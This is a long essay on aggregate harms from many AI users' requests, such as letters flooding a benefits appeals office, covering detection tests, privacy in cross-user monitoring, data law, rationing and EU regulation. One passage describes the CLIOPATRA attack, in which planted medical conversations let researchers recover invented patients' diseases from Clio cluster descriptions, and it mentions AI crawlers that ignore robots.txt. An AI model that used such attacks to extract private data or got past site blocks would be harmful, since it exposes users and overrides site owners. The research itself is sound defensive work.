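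Repeating the test with rises of 5%, 20% and 50% shows how large a rise has to be before the detector finds it reliably. The provider should also vary the shape and timing of the rise, because a detector that catches a sudden jump may miss slow growth or a rise that coincides with a holiday.

Artificially raising the counts tests only the alarm rule. To test the whole system, the provider can plant artificial conversations and see whether its software assigns them to the right office. These conversations should vary in language, length and detail as real requests do. A model asked to write 50 appeals may produce 50 similar ones, which would be easier to group than real letters. The provider should run these tests on a separate copy of its data so that invented letters stay out of the figures it sends to the office.

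The results show how strongly a lack of alarms suggests that real rises were few. Suppose the detector finds 90% of planted 10% rises within eight weeks, then raises no alarms on real data. It could still have missed real rises of that size, but probably no more than three, because if there were more than about 3.3 on average, the chance of missing them all would be below 5%. If the detector finds only 5% of the planted rises, a lack of alarms is consistent with up to 60 real ones.

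If a detector finds none of the rises planted to test it, a lack of alarms on real data is not evidence that harm isn't building up. A detector that misses all of 20 planted rises might still find up to about 14% of such rises, so the provider should plant more before concluding that the detector is useless.

The mortgage experiment shows that a sound method can miss a real disparity. With β at 1.8 and complaints mostly from applicants in good financial health, the slowest test that Dai and colleagues tried raised no alarm in any of 100 trials, even after 40,000 reports. The betting test found the disparity in 99 of the 100 trials, though it needed more than 16,000 reports on average.

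## What monitoring across users costs in privacy

To count letters to the appeals office, a provider's software has to go through conversations in which people describe their illnesses, debts and family disputes. How much privacy these people lose depends mostly on what the provider keeps afterward, which can be only a total or also a link from each conversation to the account behind it. A total is enough for uncoordinated use, because there is nobody to act against. The provider also needs the links to stop a coordinated campaign, because it has to find the operator's accounts.

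### Clio's two modes

Anthropic's Clio, which sorts conversations into clusters, can work either way. In research mode, analysts see descriptions of the clusters but never the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues built four layers of protection into this mode:

1. The model that summarizes a conversation leaves out private information.
2. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
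3. The model that describes a cluster also leaves out private information.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

To test these layers, the researchers had a model rate how identifying the text was at each stage for 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained details that pointed to one person, a small group or a specific organization. After the first layer, the figure was about 1.5%. None of the final cluster descriptions contained such details. The same model had correctly rated about 98% of 1,237 test examples, roughly half of which contained invented private details.

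Private information here includes anything that identifies a small organization, such as a business with 15 employees. The privacy layers may therefore remove the name of an overloaded team, which would make it harder for a provider to protect small recipients.

In safety mode, Clio keeps small clusters and skips the final check, and authorized staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic discloses this to users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, which calls the safety tool "a different version of Clio." When research turns up violations of Anthropic's rules, the company's standard practice is to share the aggregated data with its Safeguards team, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Both modes use the same basic method, so users depend on Anthropic's settings and access rules to keep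 them separate.

Research mode is enough to count appeals. It can also show whether tracing is justified, because the number of conversations per account is a statistic too. In the invented appeals cluster, no account had more than three conversations, so the provider had no reason to look up anyone. It would have had a reason if a dozen accounts had produced half the letters.

### Whether the layers are enough

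Cluster descriptions are riskier than totals because they can repeat details from a single conversation. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other distinctive text in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted examples, planted text leaked into the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. The leaks stopped when Mehta dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that matched known patterns. This was an easy test, because those patterns included the ones used in the planted text. The protection also removed 41% of the clusters, and a minimum of 25 conversations would hide a recipient as small as curl.

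Clio can leak private information from conversations even though it does not quote them. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that processed 1,000 real conversations from a public collection. They added artificial medical conversations as targets and tried to recover each invented patient's disease, knowing only the patient's age, gender and one symptom. With Qwen models running the system, they recovered the disease in up to 65% of cases, and nearly all their answers were correct. With Claude models, they recovered it in 17% of cases and gave no wrong answers. An AI model that guessed from only the age, gender and symptom was right in about a fifth of all cases.

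The attack worked less often on larger datasets. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the share of targets whose information leaked fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The researchers also tested Clio's final check on 163 descriptions from which they had recovered a disease. It flagged none and gave more than half of them its best privacy rating, partly because they contained no names. A model that reads a description alone can rate it as anonymous even when a reader who already knows the person's age and symptoms could tell who it describes.

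The attack requires someone to plant conversations in the data. When the researchers reported it, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned whether the attack was feasible and listed protections it was exploring. In an appendix published in August 2026, Anthropic judged such attacks possible but too difficult to be worth the reward. An attacker would not know a study's timing or question in advance. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large number of conversations, form a large enough cluster and get past automated and human review.

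Anthropic also commissioned an audit from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and the clusters from the three outside studies that Anthropic hosted in 2026. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

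Annamalai and colleagues replied that the audit does not rule out their attack. Outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance and so know what to plant. Clio's protection would then depend mainly on how hard it is to insert very large numbers of conversations, and malicious actors reportedly do this already, as in the campaigns to copy Claude.

Both sides can be right, because they tested different things. The auditors examined published results for traces of real users, while the NeurIPS team attacked a small copy with invented patients. Neither test measured how often an active attack would succeed against a full-sized study. Sampling offers some protection. If a provider has 7 million conversations a week and analyzes 250,000 of them, each conversation has a 3.6% chance of being included. Peter Kairouz, a co-author of the attack, works at Google and helped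 develop Urania, a competing system, but anyone can check the results against the published method.

A provider that only counts appeals can avoid this dispute over descriptions, since a total contains no text. But a total can still reveal one person's answer. Suppose a provider publishes a total only if it covers at least 100 users, and one attacker runs 99 of the 100 accounts in it. The attacker can subtract their own answers from the total to find the remaining user's answer.

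### The formula for differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction by adding random noise to the published result. Liu and colleagues, who developed Urania, use the standard definition. A method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the chance of any result. δ (delta) is a very small allowance, such as one in 100,000, for cases where that limit fails. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, adding or removing a record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a person was in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result. If ε is 0.1, they could become at most 52.5%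 sure.

For a simple count, the provider adds a random whole number that is usually close to zero. Each step away from zero makes the number less likely by a factor of e^ε. Suppose the true count is 4,000 and the provider adds 2, publishing 4,002. Without one particular person, the true count would have been 3,999, and the same result would have required noise of 3. Noise of 3 is less likely than noise of 2 by a factor of e^ε, the most the definition allows, so a reader cannot tell with confidence whether that person was counted.

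The typical error is about k√2/ε, where k is the most that one person can add to the counts. If each person counts once, the errors are:

| Privacy parameter ε | Typical error | Error for a count of 4,000 | Error for a count of 960 | Error for a count of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.04% | 0.15% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 118% |

The error does not grow with the count, so even with strong privacy a provider could publish a useful figure for the 960 accounts that ask about the appeals office. The weekly number of drafting requests already varies by about 25, and noise of 14 would raise that only to about 29 (the square root of 25² + 14²), so the cumulative-sum alarm would work almost as well as before.

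The same noise would hide a campaign of 12 accounts. A setting that protects one person at 0.1 protects 12 people together at 1.2, so any result could be at most about three times as likely with the campaign as without it. Noisy counts also would not identify the accounts. Strong privacy therefore suits large totals from uncoordinated use, but finding small campaigns needs something like Clio's safety mode. Noise is also a problem for small recipients, because noise of 14 would hide curl's eight reports a week. For them, a provider could use a weaker setting, such as 1, or share the exact number privately with the recipient, who already sees the reports.

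Privacy protection weakens each time a person is counted. If a provider publishes a weekly figure with a privacy-loss limit of 0.1, the limit for someone counted in all 52 weeks rises to 5.2 for the year, while it stays at 0.1 for someone counted only once. The provider could keep everyone at 0.1 by counting each person only once a year, but it would then miss repeat letters and have to keep a record of which accounts it had already counted.

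### Finding topics costs more than counting them

Urania applies differential privacy to the search for topics. It clusters conversations much as Clio does, but with a noisy version of k-means. It also adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that seem too small. In each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and chooses up to five keywords for each from a fixed list, typically about 200 words long. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common ones. Another model describes the cluster from these keywords without seeing the conversations, so nobody can trick it into repeating them.

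Each of these steps uses part of the privacy parameter, and the parts add up. At the weakest setting the researchers tested, a total of about 17, Urania found 72% of the topics that a version of Clio without noise had found. At the strongest, a total of about 5, it found 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even a total of 5 allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely. A count of appeals with the parameter set to 1 is far more private and almost exact. Privacy is therefore another reason to count letters to known offices with a fixed question, and to search for new topics only in occasional studies.

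An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions to those of the version without noise in 62–70% of comparisons, perhaps because common keywords made them more focused. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) also reports a privacy test in which an attacker tried to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the version without noise, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

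Even the less private system looks fairly safe by those scores, probably because the attack was too weak to show its flaws. Annamalai and colleagues tried their stronger attack on a version of Urania with Claude models. At a privacy parameter of 25, only 48% of the diseases they recovered were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. At 50, 65% were correct, and with Qwen models 100% were. The formula guarantees almost no privacy at either setting, so the noise gave more protection than the theory promised, but that protection was limited.

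### Protecting a conversation or a person

Differential privacy protects one record, which can be a single conversation or everything a person has written. Urania treats each conversation as a record. If someone has 30 conversations about an illness, each protected with a parameter of 0.1, the parameter for that person is 3, which is a weaker guarantee. A reader who cannot tell whether any one conversation is in the data might still be able to tell that the person often asked about the illness.

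Companies often publish the parameter without making this difference clear. Apple documents its guarantees for each time a device sends data. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* converted them into guarantees per user per day and got values from 2 to 16 for several features. At a value of 16, one person's data can make a result almost nine million times as likely. NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy relatively mature but notes that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. In March 2025, it finalized guidelines meant to help organizations judge and compare claims about differential privacy.

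To protect people rather than conversations, a provider must limit how much each person contributes. It could count a user once per office per week, however many drafts they ask for. If it also let each user count toward up to five offices, the typical error at a parameter of 1 would rise from 1.4 to about 7. Such limits suit the appeals office, since most people write only one letter. They work less well for users who run hundreds of automated tasks, because the provider would ignore most of their use.

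### Analysis in sealed hardware

Noise protects people from readers of the published figures, but not from the provider's own staff. Google has built a system to protect them from both. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it uses trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

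A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service releases the keys only to those programs, and both the service and the programs run in sealed hardware. A language model answers a question about each upload, such as what its topic is. Another program counts the answers and adds noise, and only the noisy totals leave the hardware. Google publishes the code and a record of the approved programs, so outsiders can check that the system adds the promised noise.

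Google uses this system for Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain that it classifies transcripts from users who turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. They give a privacy parameter of 1 for each user, but the technical paper describes protection for each upload. Both can be true if each user uploads only once per count, but the system did not enforce that limit. Google plans to group uploads by user inside the sealed hardware.

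The hardware limits how much a provider can analyze. According to Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Google's production system runs only on ordinary processors, uses a model with 4 billion parameters and handles up to about 100,000 inputs at a time. A provider with 7 million conversations a week would need about 70 batches to analyze them all. Models with more than 20 billion parameters are still difficult to run because of speed and memory limits, though Google is working on support for faster chips.

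A small model can probably detect when someone wants to appeal a benefits decision, but it will make more mistakes than a large one. If it runs in sealed hardware, nobody can check a sample of its matches to correct the count, so the provider would have to measure the error rate on public conversations, which may differ from those of its own users.

Sealed hardware can also leak information. An operator might learn something from the length of the encrypted data or the time a program takes, and researchers have found attacks on current processors. Sealing the analysis helps less for a chatbot than for Recorder. Unless the chatbot itself runs in sealed hardware, the provider receives every conversation in readable form to answer it, and may keep a copy in its logs.

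### What data protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when software reads a conversation about an identifiable person, even if the software outputs only a total. Its purpose limitation rule bars a company from reusing personal data in ways that conflict with the purpose it collected them for. Reuse for statistics counts as compatible if the company has suitable safeguards, but the regulation's preamble adds that statistical results should not support "measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person." A provider could therefore count appeals each week as statistics, but it would need a separate justification, such as a legitimate interest in preventing abuse, to produce a list of accounts to ban.

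Data minimization means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. To count appeals, the provider needs to know which office a letter is for, but not what disability the sender has. Asking a yes-or-no question about each conversation is therefore easier to defend than summarizing the whole conversation. Many appeals also mention illness, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for using health data, so the provider has to show that it meets one of those conditions before its software processes these letters for statistics.

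Truly anonymous results fall outside the regulation. Anthropic judges its published clusters by three criteria from European regulators' draft guidelines: nobody should be able to single out a person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer anything specific about an individual. The company also adopts the UK data protection authority's "motivated intruder" test, which is whether a competent person trying to identify someone could do so using any public resource.

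The GDPR also limits how long companies may keep personal data. A provider needs only anonymous weekly totals to track requests aimed at an office it already knows about. But if it learns in June that people are flooding another office, it can count only the conversations it still has, and cannot tell whether the same thing happened the previous June. Keeping conversations longer would solve this, but the provider would then be storing millions of private conversations in case one of them mattered later.

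### When courts ask for the logs

A provider does not fully control how long it keeps data. In May 2025, a US judge hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. In November, the judge ordered the company to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed handing over only the conversations relevant to the case, but a higher judge upheld the order in January 2026.

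The users had nothing to do with the dispute. The court relied on the removal of identifying details and an order restricting who could see the conversations. But removing names may not be enough, as the attack on Clio showed.

Monitoring can make this risk worse or leave it almost unchanged, depending on what the provider stores. If it stores a list of accounts that contested benefits decisions, a court or government can demand the list, but if it stores only the number 980, it has nothing about any individual to hand over. The cluster descriptions and per-account records that help investigators are also files that would not otherwise exist.

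### Facts about groups

Even a perfectly anonymous count can harm people as a group. Suppose a provider finds that appeals from one small town have tripled. A government could use the figure to help the local office, or to accuse the town's residents of abusing the system. Differential privacy does not prevent such an accusation, because removing any one resident would barely change the count. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that aggregated data could expose sensitive facts about a community, and Clio does not support analysis by location.

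Anthropic considers it a privacy harm when its data reveal something about a small, recognizable group, such as one local religious congregation. It does not count facts about large groups, such as how many users are looking for jobs. The appeals office needs something in between, since it has to know how many letters to expect but not which neighborhoods they come from. If the provider sends only a total for each office, the figure helps with hiring staff but can hardly be used to blame anyone. The exception is an office that serves a single small town, because its total reveals something about that town.

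### Whether people hold back

People who feel watched may stop asking for help. Mehta suggests that users might avoid questions about mental health, domestic violence or immigration, but offers no data. The best-known evidence comes from 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that readership of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism dropped immediately after the revelations, and that the longer-term trend turned downward too. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar drop in Google searches for terms people considered sensitive.

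These studies concern secret government surveillance, which is more frightening than a company's announced count of topics. They show that people can change what they read when they learn that someone may be watching, but not how AI users would react to a weekly count. The Stanford group's 2026 results suggest that many people still trusted Claude with important matters more than a year after Anthropic published its work on Clio. But the study could not include anyone who had stopped using Claude, and many users have probably never heard of Clio.

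Holding back would also spoil the measurement, because people who switched to a model on their own computers would drop out of the provider's count. They would probably have the most to hide or the most technical skill, while others might not appeal at all.

### The case for not monitoring

On one view, the safest provider is one that never builds a tool for monitoring across users. People who write to the appeals office have done nothing wrong, and the office can count its own letters, including those the provider never sees, without anyone reading their conversations. Once a provider has software that uses a model to answer a question about every conversation, it can change the question by rewriting one sentence. A government that wanted to know who planned to join a protest could demand that the provider make that change. In Google's system, the published rules fix how much noise the software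 adds, but not the question the model answers, so the system could produce a noisy count of protesters even on sealed hardware.

A supporter of monitoring can reply that most large providers already scan conversations for misuse, and that Clio's safety mode links results to accounts. Refusing to count appeals would leave that ability in place but keep the public from benefiting from it. A total per office, with noise added and a published list of questions, adds little to what the provider already knows about its users.

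The reply works better for some harms than for others. The appeals office could share its own intake figures, so a provider would need a good reason to read private conversations for a less complete count, such as finding out how much of the growth comes from its assistant. When the harm has no single recipient, as with stock advice or papers based on one health survey, only providers can add up the requests while there is still time to act. The groups involved in these cases are usually large enough for strong privacy protection.

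## Setting limits on shared use

Suppose a provider has confirmed that the appeals office receives 1,200 letters a week, 100 more than it can handle, and that no campaign is behind them. The provider has no account to ban, so unless the office can handle more letters or each one takes less work, someone has to decide who waits, who pays and who goes without.

Communities have had to limit shared use of water, pasture and timber for centuries. In *Governing the commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared long-lasting systems whose users made the rules themselves, to find what features the systems shared.

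### Water theft in Castellón

In fifteenth-century Castellón, in eastern Spain, about 1,000 farming households shared water from canals. Each farm took its turn in a fixed order, and a full round lasted about two weeks. Each farmer had roughly 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 across the community. Surviving books of fines from 1443 and 1486 record about 200 such thefts a year, or 0.8% of the chances. The guards must have missed some, but even if the true number was four times as high, farmers followed the rules about 97% of the time.

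The punishments were mild, with most fines no more than a few pennies, and two-thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book again. Guards made about two-thirds of the accusations and farmers made the rest. In rotation systems like this, watching others takes little effort, because the farmer who is next in line is already waiting by the canal. Ostrom argues that people willingly follow a rule when they can see that it works and that others follow it too.

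### Eight principles and how they fit AI use

The successful communities had very different rules, but Ostrom found seven features that they shared and an eighth in the larger systems. She called the list speculative and did not claim that every feature was necessary. The table applies it to the appeals letters:

| Ostrom's principle | How it fits the appeals letters |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends | Poor fit: anyone with a decision to contest may write |
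| Rules suit local conditions | Possible: each office can have its own limit, in hours of work |
| Most users can help change the rules | Missing: providers write their terms of use alone |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Missing: the provider has a count but does not answer to appellants or the office |
| Penalties start small and grow | Nothing to punish: no sender has broken a rule |
| Disputes have a quick, cheap forum | Missing: someone whom a limit blocks may have nobody to complain to |
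| Government lets users make their own rules | Uncertain: competition law restricts agreements between rival companies |
| Large systems have several layers of rules | Possible: the office, providers and a regulator could each take one |

A more basic cause of the poor fit than missing institutions is that most appellants write once, never meet and cannot see how many others are writing. In Ostrom's cases, by contrast, the same families farmed the same plots for generations and cared about their reputations.

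The providers resemble Ostrom's farmers more closely. There are few of them, they expect to deal with each other for years, and a neutral body could count the letters each one helps write. They could agree to warn an office when its load reaches a certain level, and to shorten the letters they help write when the office is full. A provider that ignored the agreement could face a private reminder, then publicity, then a regulator. But the providers' assistants account for only 950 of the 1,200 letters. If the providers alone had to remove 100 letters, they would need to cut their own total by about 11%, while people who write by hand or run a model at home would carry on as before.

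A limit also has to seem reasonable to the people it affects. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles on common land before the official opening day. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had chosen the wrong date. The village fined them, but had them pay the fine as a donation to the school. Appellants have legal deadlines, so a limit that made them miss one would give them a similarly good reason to get around it.

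### Measures that turn nobody away

Telling the recipient is the obvious first step, because it doesn't restrict users. The appeals office needs about 9% more capacity to handle 1,200 letters. It can hire more staff if it has enough notice and money.

The provider can also make each letter quicker to handle. Suppose its assistant puts the decision number, the disputed point and the evidence at the top and leaves out the padding, so that its 700 letters take 20% less time to read. The office's load then falls by the equivalent of 140 letters, to 1,060. The measure is fair only if short letters succeed as often as long ones, which the office can check.

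Spreading requests over time helps with a temporary spike but not with a lasting overload. Suppose an office can handle 1,100 letters a week, and a news story brings in 1,400 in one week, followed by three weeks of 1,000. The office starts the second week with 300 letters waiting. If the assistant asked people with distant deadlines to send their letters later, the office could receive 1,100 in each of the four weeks. The postponed letters would wait with their senders instead of at the office, where they would delay help for someone whose rent is due. If 1,200 letters arrived every week, postponing them wouldn't help because no later week would have spare capacity.

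Varying the answers doesn't help the appeals office, which might prefer letters in a standard format. It helps more in markets. In the earlier example of a million investors, halving the correlation between their errors would cut the typical gap between purchases and sales from about 224,000 shares to about 158,000. A provider can reasonably vary its advice when several products or investments are about equally good, but not when one answer is correct.

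The provider could also add a step before a letter is sent, in which the assistant asks whether the user has already appealed and whether a phone call might settle the matter. If one in seven of the provider's users found that they didn't need a letter, the overload would end. But extra steps also stop people who are ill, exhausted or unsure of the language. The provider can test for this by showing the step to a random half of users and following up with everyone who asked for a letter. If the people who gave up had cases as strong as those of the people who continued, the step is only discouraging people.

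Refusal should be a last resort, and the more a user stands to lose, the later it should come. An AI agent that stops fetching pages from an overloaded website usually does little harm to its user, because another site may have the answer. But a person may lose an income if an assistant refuses to help with their appeal.

### A queue, a quota and a fee

Three irrigation systems near Castellón show the main ways to ration a scarce resource. In Valencia, farmers waited in a fixed order and then took all the water they needed, without knowing exactly when their turn would come. In Murcia, each farmer had a fixed time slot but did not know how much water would flow. In Alicante, farmers could buy and sell hours of water, some of them at a Sunday auction. Ostrom points out that only Alicante, which has had a large reservoir since 1594, holds an auction. Farmers there can find out how much water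 is stored, so they know roughly how much they will get for each hour they buy.

At the appeals office, these methods would favor different people:

| Method | Who gains | Who loses or is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | People who can afford to wait | People who need the money now |
| Quota on the provider's letters | People who ask early in the week, and everyone who uses another tool | One in seven of the provider's users |
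| Fee for each appeal | People with money and a lot at stake | Poor people and those with small claims |

A quota would have to cut the provider's letters from 700 to 600 a week. If the 100 people turned away each week could come back the next, the provider would build up its own waiting list, which would reach 5,200 after a year. This would move the queue from a public office, which has a duty to answer, to a company, which does not. If the people turned away could not come back, the provider would in effect be refusing to help them.

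A fee sorts people by what they stand to gain and what they can afford, so it can deter strong cases as well as the weak ones its supporters hope will drop out. A person with a 90% chance of winning $500 expects to gain $450, while a person with a 10% chance of winning $10,000 expects to gain $1,000. A $500 fee deters the first person but not the second, although the first has a much stronger case.

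In July 2013, Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for taking an employer to a tribunal, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they prevented access to justice, and the government accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only the stronger cases were still going ahead. Charging the AI provider is easier to defend, because the provider profits from the letters and the money could pay for the extra staff. The provider might pass the charge on to users, but the amount would be small when spread over all its subscribers.

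A queue is the fairest of these methods if the office can put urgent cases first. Valencia did something similar in severe droughts, when the crops in most need got water before the others. Suppose 120 of the 1,200 weekly letters are urgent and the office answers them first, which leaves time for 980 of the rest. After a year of overload, the ordinary letters would wait about 5.3 weeks instead of 4.7, so protecting the urgent cases makes everyone else wait about four days longer. The backlog still grows by 100 letters a week, so the queue only gives the office more time to hire.

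### Asking the model to imagine every sender

A provider could also try to train the model to consider the combined effect of many similar requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its models, gives the example of 1,000 different users who all ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Because so many people write to Claude, its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices," so it should look for the best response to everyone who might plausibly send the same message.

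This works well for mixed intentions. Suppose N people send a message, a share p of them misuse the answer and each misuse does harm h, while every other sender gains a benefit b. The policy of answering is worth:

N × [(1 − p)b − ph]

The number of senders, N, multiplies the whole expression, so it affects how much good or harm the policy does but not which of the two is larger. Claude therefore needs a rough idea of who is asking, but not of how many people are asking. It should refuse if the possible harm is extreme, even when only one sender in a million would cause it. If the harm is slight, Claude can help even when most senders have bad intentions.

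The appeals letters need a different formula. If each letter brings its sender a benefit b and an overload does total harm D(N), answering all N senders has a net benefit of Nb − D(N). D is zero up to about 1,100 letters and grows after that, so a model that assumes exactly 1,000 senders will find no problem. The number in the exercise is only an illustration, and a model can't determine the real number from a single conversation. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026) points out that different instances of a model do not share memory, so a model has much less context than a human employee on all the ways it is used.

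Even knowing the correct number would not solve the problem if the only choices were to help or refuse. Helping everyone would overload the office, while refusing everyone would leave it with 700 fewer letters and many idle staff.

The exercise is more useful for deciding what kind of letter to write. A model that considers thousands of similar appeals can infer that the office would prefer short ones. Anthropic applies the same thinking to opinions. Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, so Anthropic warns against a "homogenization of views" in Claude's constitution.

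The provider can supply the missing number. It could tell the model that the office is over capacity and takes five weeks to reply, and the model could pass this on and let the user decide when to write. The model should not quietly write a worse letter or guess at an overload it has no evidence for. Anthropic warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and says that Claude is not the last line of defense because the company has other safeguards. Claude's constitution generally favors good judgment over fixed rules but accepts rules where individual judgment may not be robust enough. Accumulated requests are a strong candidate for such a rule because a model cannot judge their combined effect without knowing how many there are.

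### Rules for crawlers and submissions

Since 1994, website owners have been able to list in a file called robots.txt which automated programs may fetch which pages. Under the internet standard that defines the file, these rules are not a form of access authorization, so they work only if the programs obey. *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to respect such signals when they crawl the web.

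Compliance with robots.txt is inconsistent. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported that AI bots ignored the file in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit benefits from alarm about the problem, but independent research has also found poor compliance. A 2025 Duke University study found that bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all.

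Robots.txt is weakest for the traffic most relevant to aggregate harm, which is pages fetched at a user's request. OpenAI says that robots.txt may not apply when ChatGPT fetches pages this way. That is defensible for one user, who could have opened the page in a browser. But ten thousand such fetches put as much load on a small site as a crawler would, and the site's owner has no agreed way to ask for fewer.

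Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began testing paid crawling in July 2025. A site owner can let a crawler in free, block it or set a price per request. If there is a price, the crawler is told what it is and gets the page only if it agrees to pay. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but Cloudflare can withhold the page from any crawler it recognizes. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to reach sites that had blocked them. Perplexity denied it and said that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with someone else's.

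Caps on submissions are easier to enforce because the recipient can count what arrives and reject the excess. The US National Institutes of Health has its six-application limit, and Amazon has limited self-publishing authors to three new books a day since September 2023. The artificial intelligence conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 instead charged $100 per paper but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors had submitted another, so the charge fell on heavy users. The money went to support reviewers. People can evade per-account caps by opening more accounts, and none of these rules would reduce a flood of submissions from people who each submit once.

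### Who should set the limit

The recipient has a strong claim to set the limit. The appeals office sees every letter, including those written by hand, knows which are urgent, and has a legal duty to answer. Only the office can add capacity. But an office that dislikes complaints may welcome a limit on them, and some governments keep their procedures burdensome on purpose.

The provider can act faster than the office, since it may notice growth weeks earlier and can change its assistant's writing overnight. Supporters of action by providers can also argue that providers cannot be neutral, because an assistant that offers to draft an appeal at the end of every conversation already affects how many people appeal. The provider earns money from this use, so it is fair to expect some effort from it in return.

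A company that rations lawful complaints decides whose complaints reach the government. Suppose thousands of people use an assistant to complain to a data protection authority about the company that runs it. The authority falls behind, and the company slows down the letters, saying it wants to protect a public service. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it was protecting the authority or itself. The same danger arises if a provider limits letters to legislators during a debate, when a sudden rise in messages may be what the legislators ought to notice. Even a neutral limit would favor people who wrote first.

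A regulator can bind all providers at once, so that one provider's restraint does not send its users to a rival. It can also make rules in public, and a court can review them. But regulators are slow. At 2% growth a week, the appeals office goes from coping comfortably to being overloaded in five weeks, and few regulators finish a consultation in that time.

It therefore makes sense to divide the powers by how much damage their misuse could do. A provider can count, warn and write shorter letters on its own authority, because none of this stops anyone from appealing. The office should decide the order in which it answers appeals. Anything that stops someone from making a lawful request should require a public rule and a way to contest it.

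### What EU law requires

Two EU laws use the term "systemic risk," and neither clearly covers the appeals office. The AI Act applies the term to the most capable general-purpose models. Its definition seems to include aggregate harm, since it covers negative effects on "the society as a whole, that can be propagated at scale," as quoted by Emergo by UL, a consulting firm for medical device makers. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a much weaker model can write a letter to a benefits office.

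Providers of these models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice explains how. The risks it lists include harm to public health, fundamental rights and society, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organization. A provider could count overloaded public services as one of these harms, but officials have emphasized other risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the European Commission named cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

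The code also requires providers to go through the full risk process before major decisions, such as releasing a model or significantly updating it, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. But an overload can build up between releases with no change to the model. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems built on them, so a charity that runs an appeals tool has no duties under it.

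Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Anyone can now report a suspected violation to the Commission's AI Office (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The appeals office could do this, but it would have to identify a broken rule, and a backlog is not a violation. The regulator also has limited capacity, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

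The Digital Services Act comes closer, because it requires the largest online services to assess risks from how people use them as well as from their design. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, elections, public security and users' well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. A lawyer could argue that delayed appeals weaken the fundamental right to an effective remedy, but nobody has tested that argument.

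It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the designation is based on the 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but most people know ChatGPT as a chat service, which does not always search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If they are wrong, the law would cover using ChatGPT to search for the office's address but perhaps not to write the letter.

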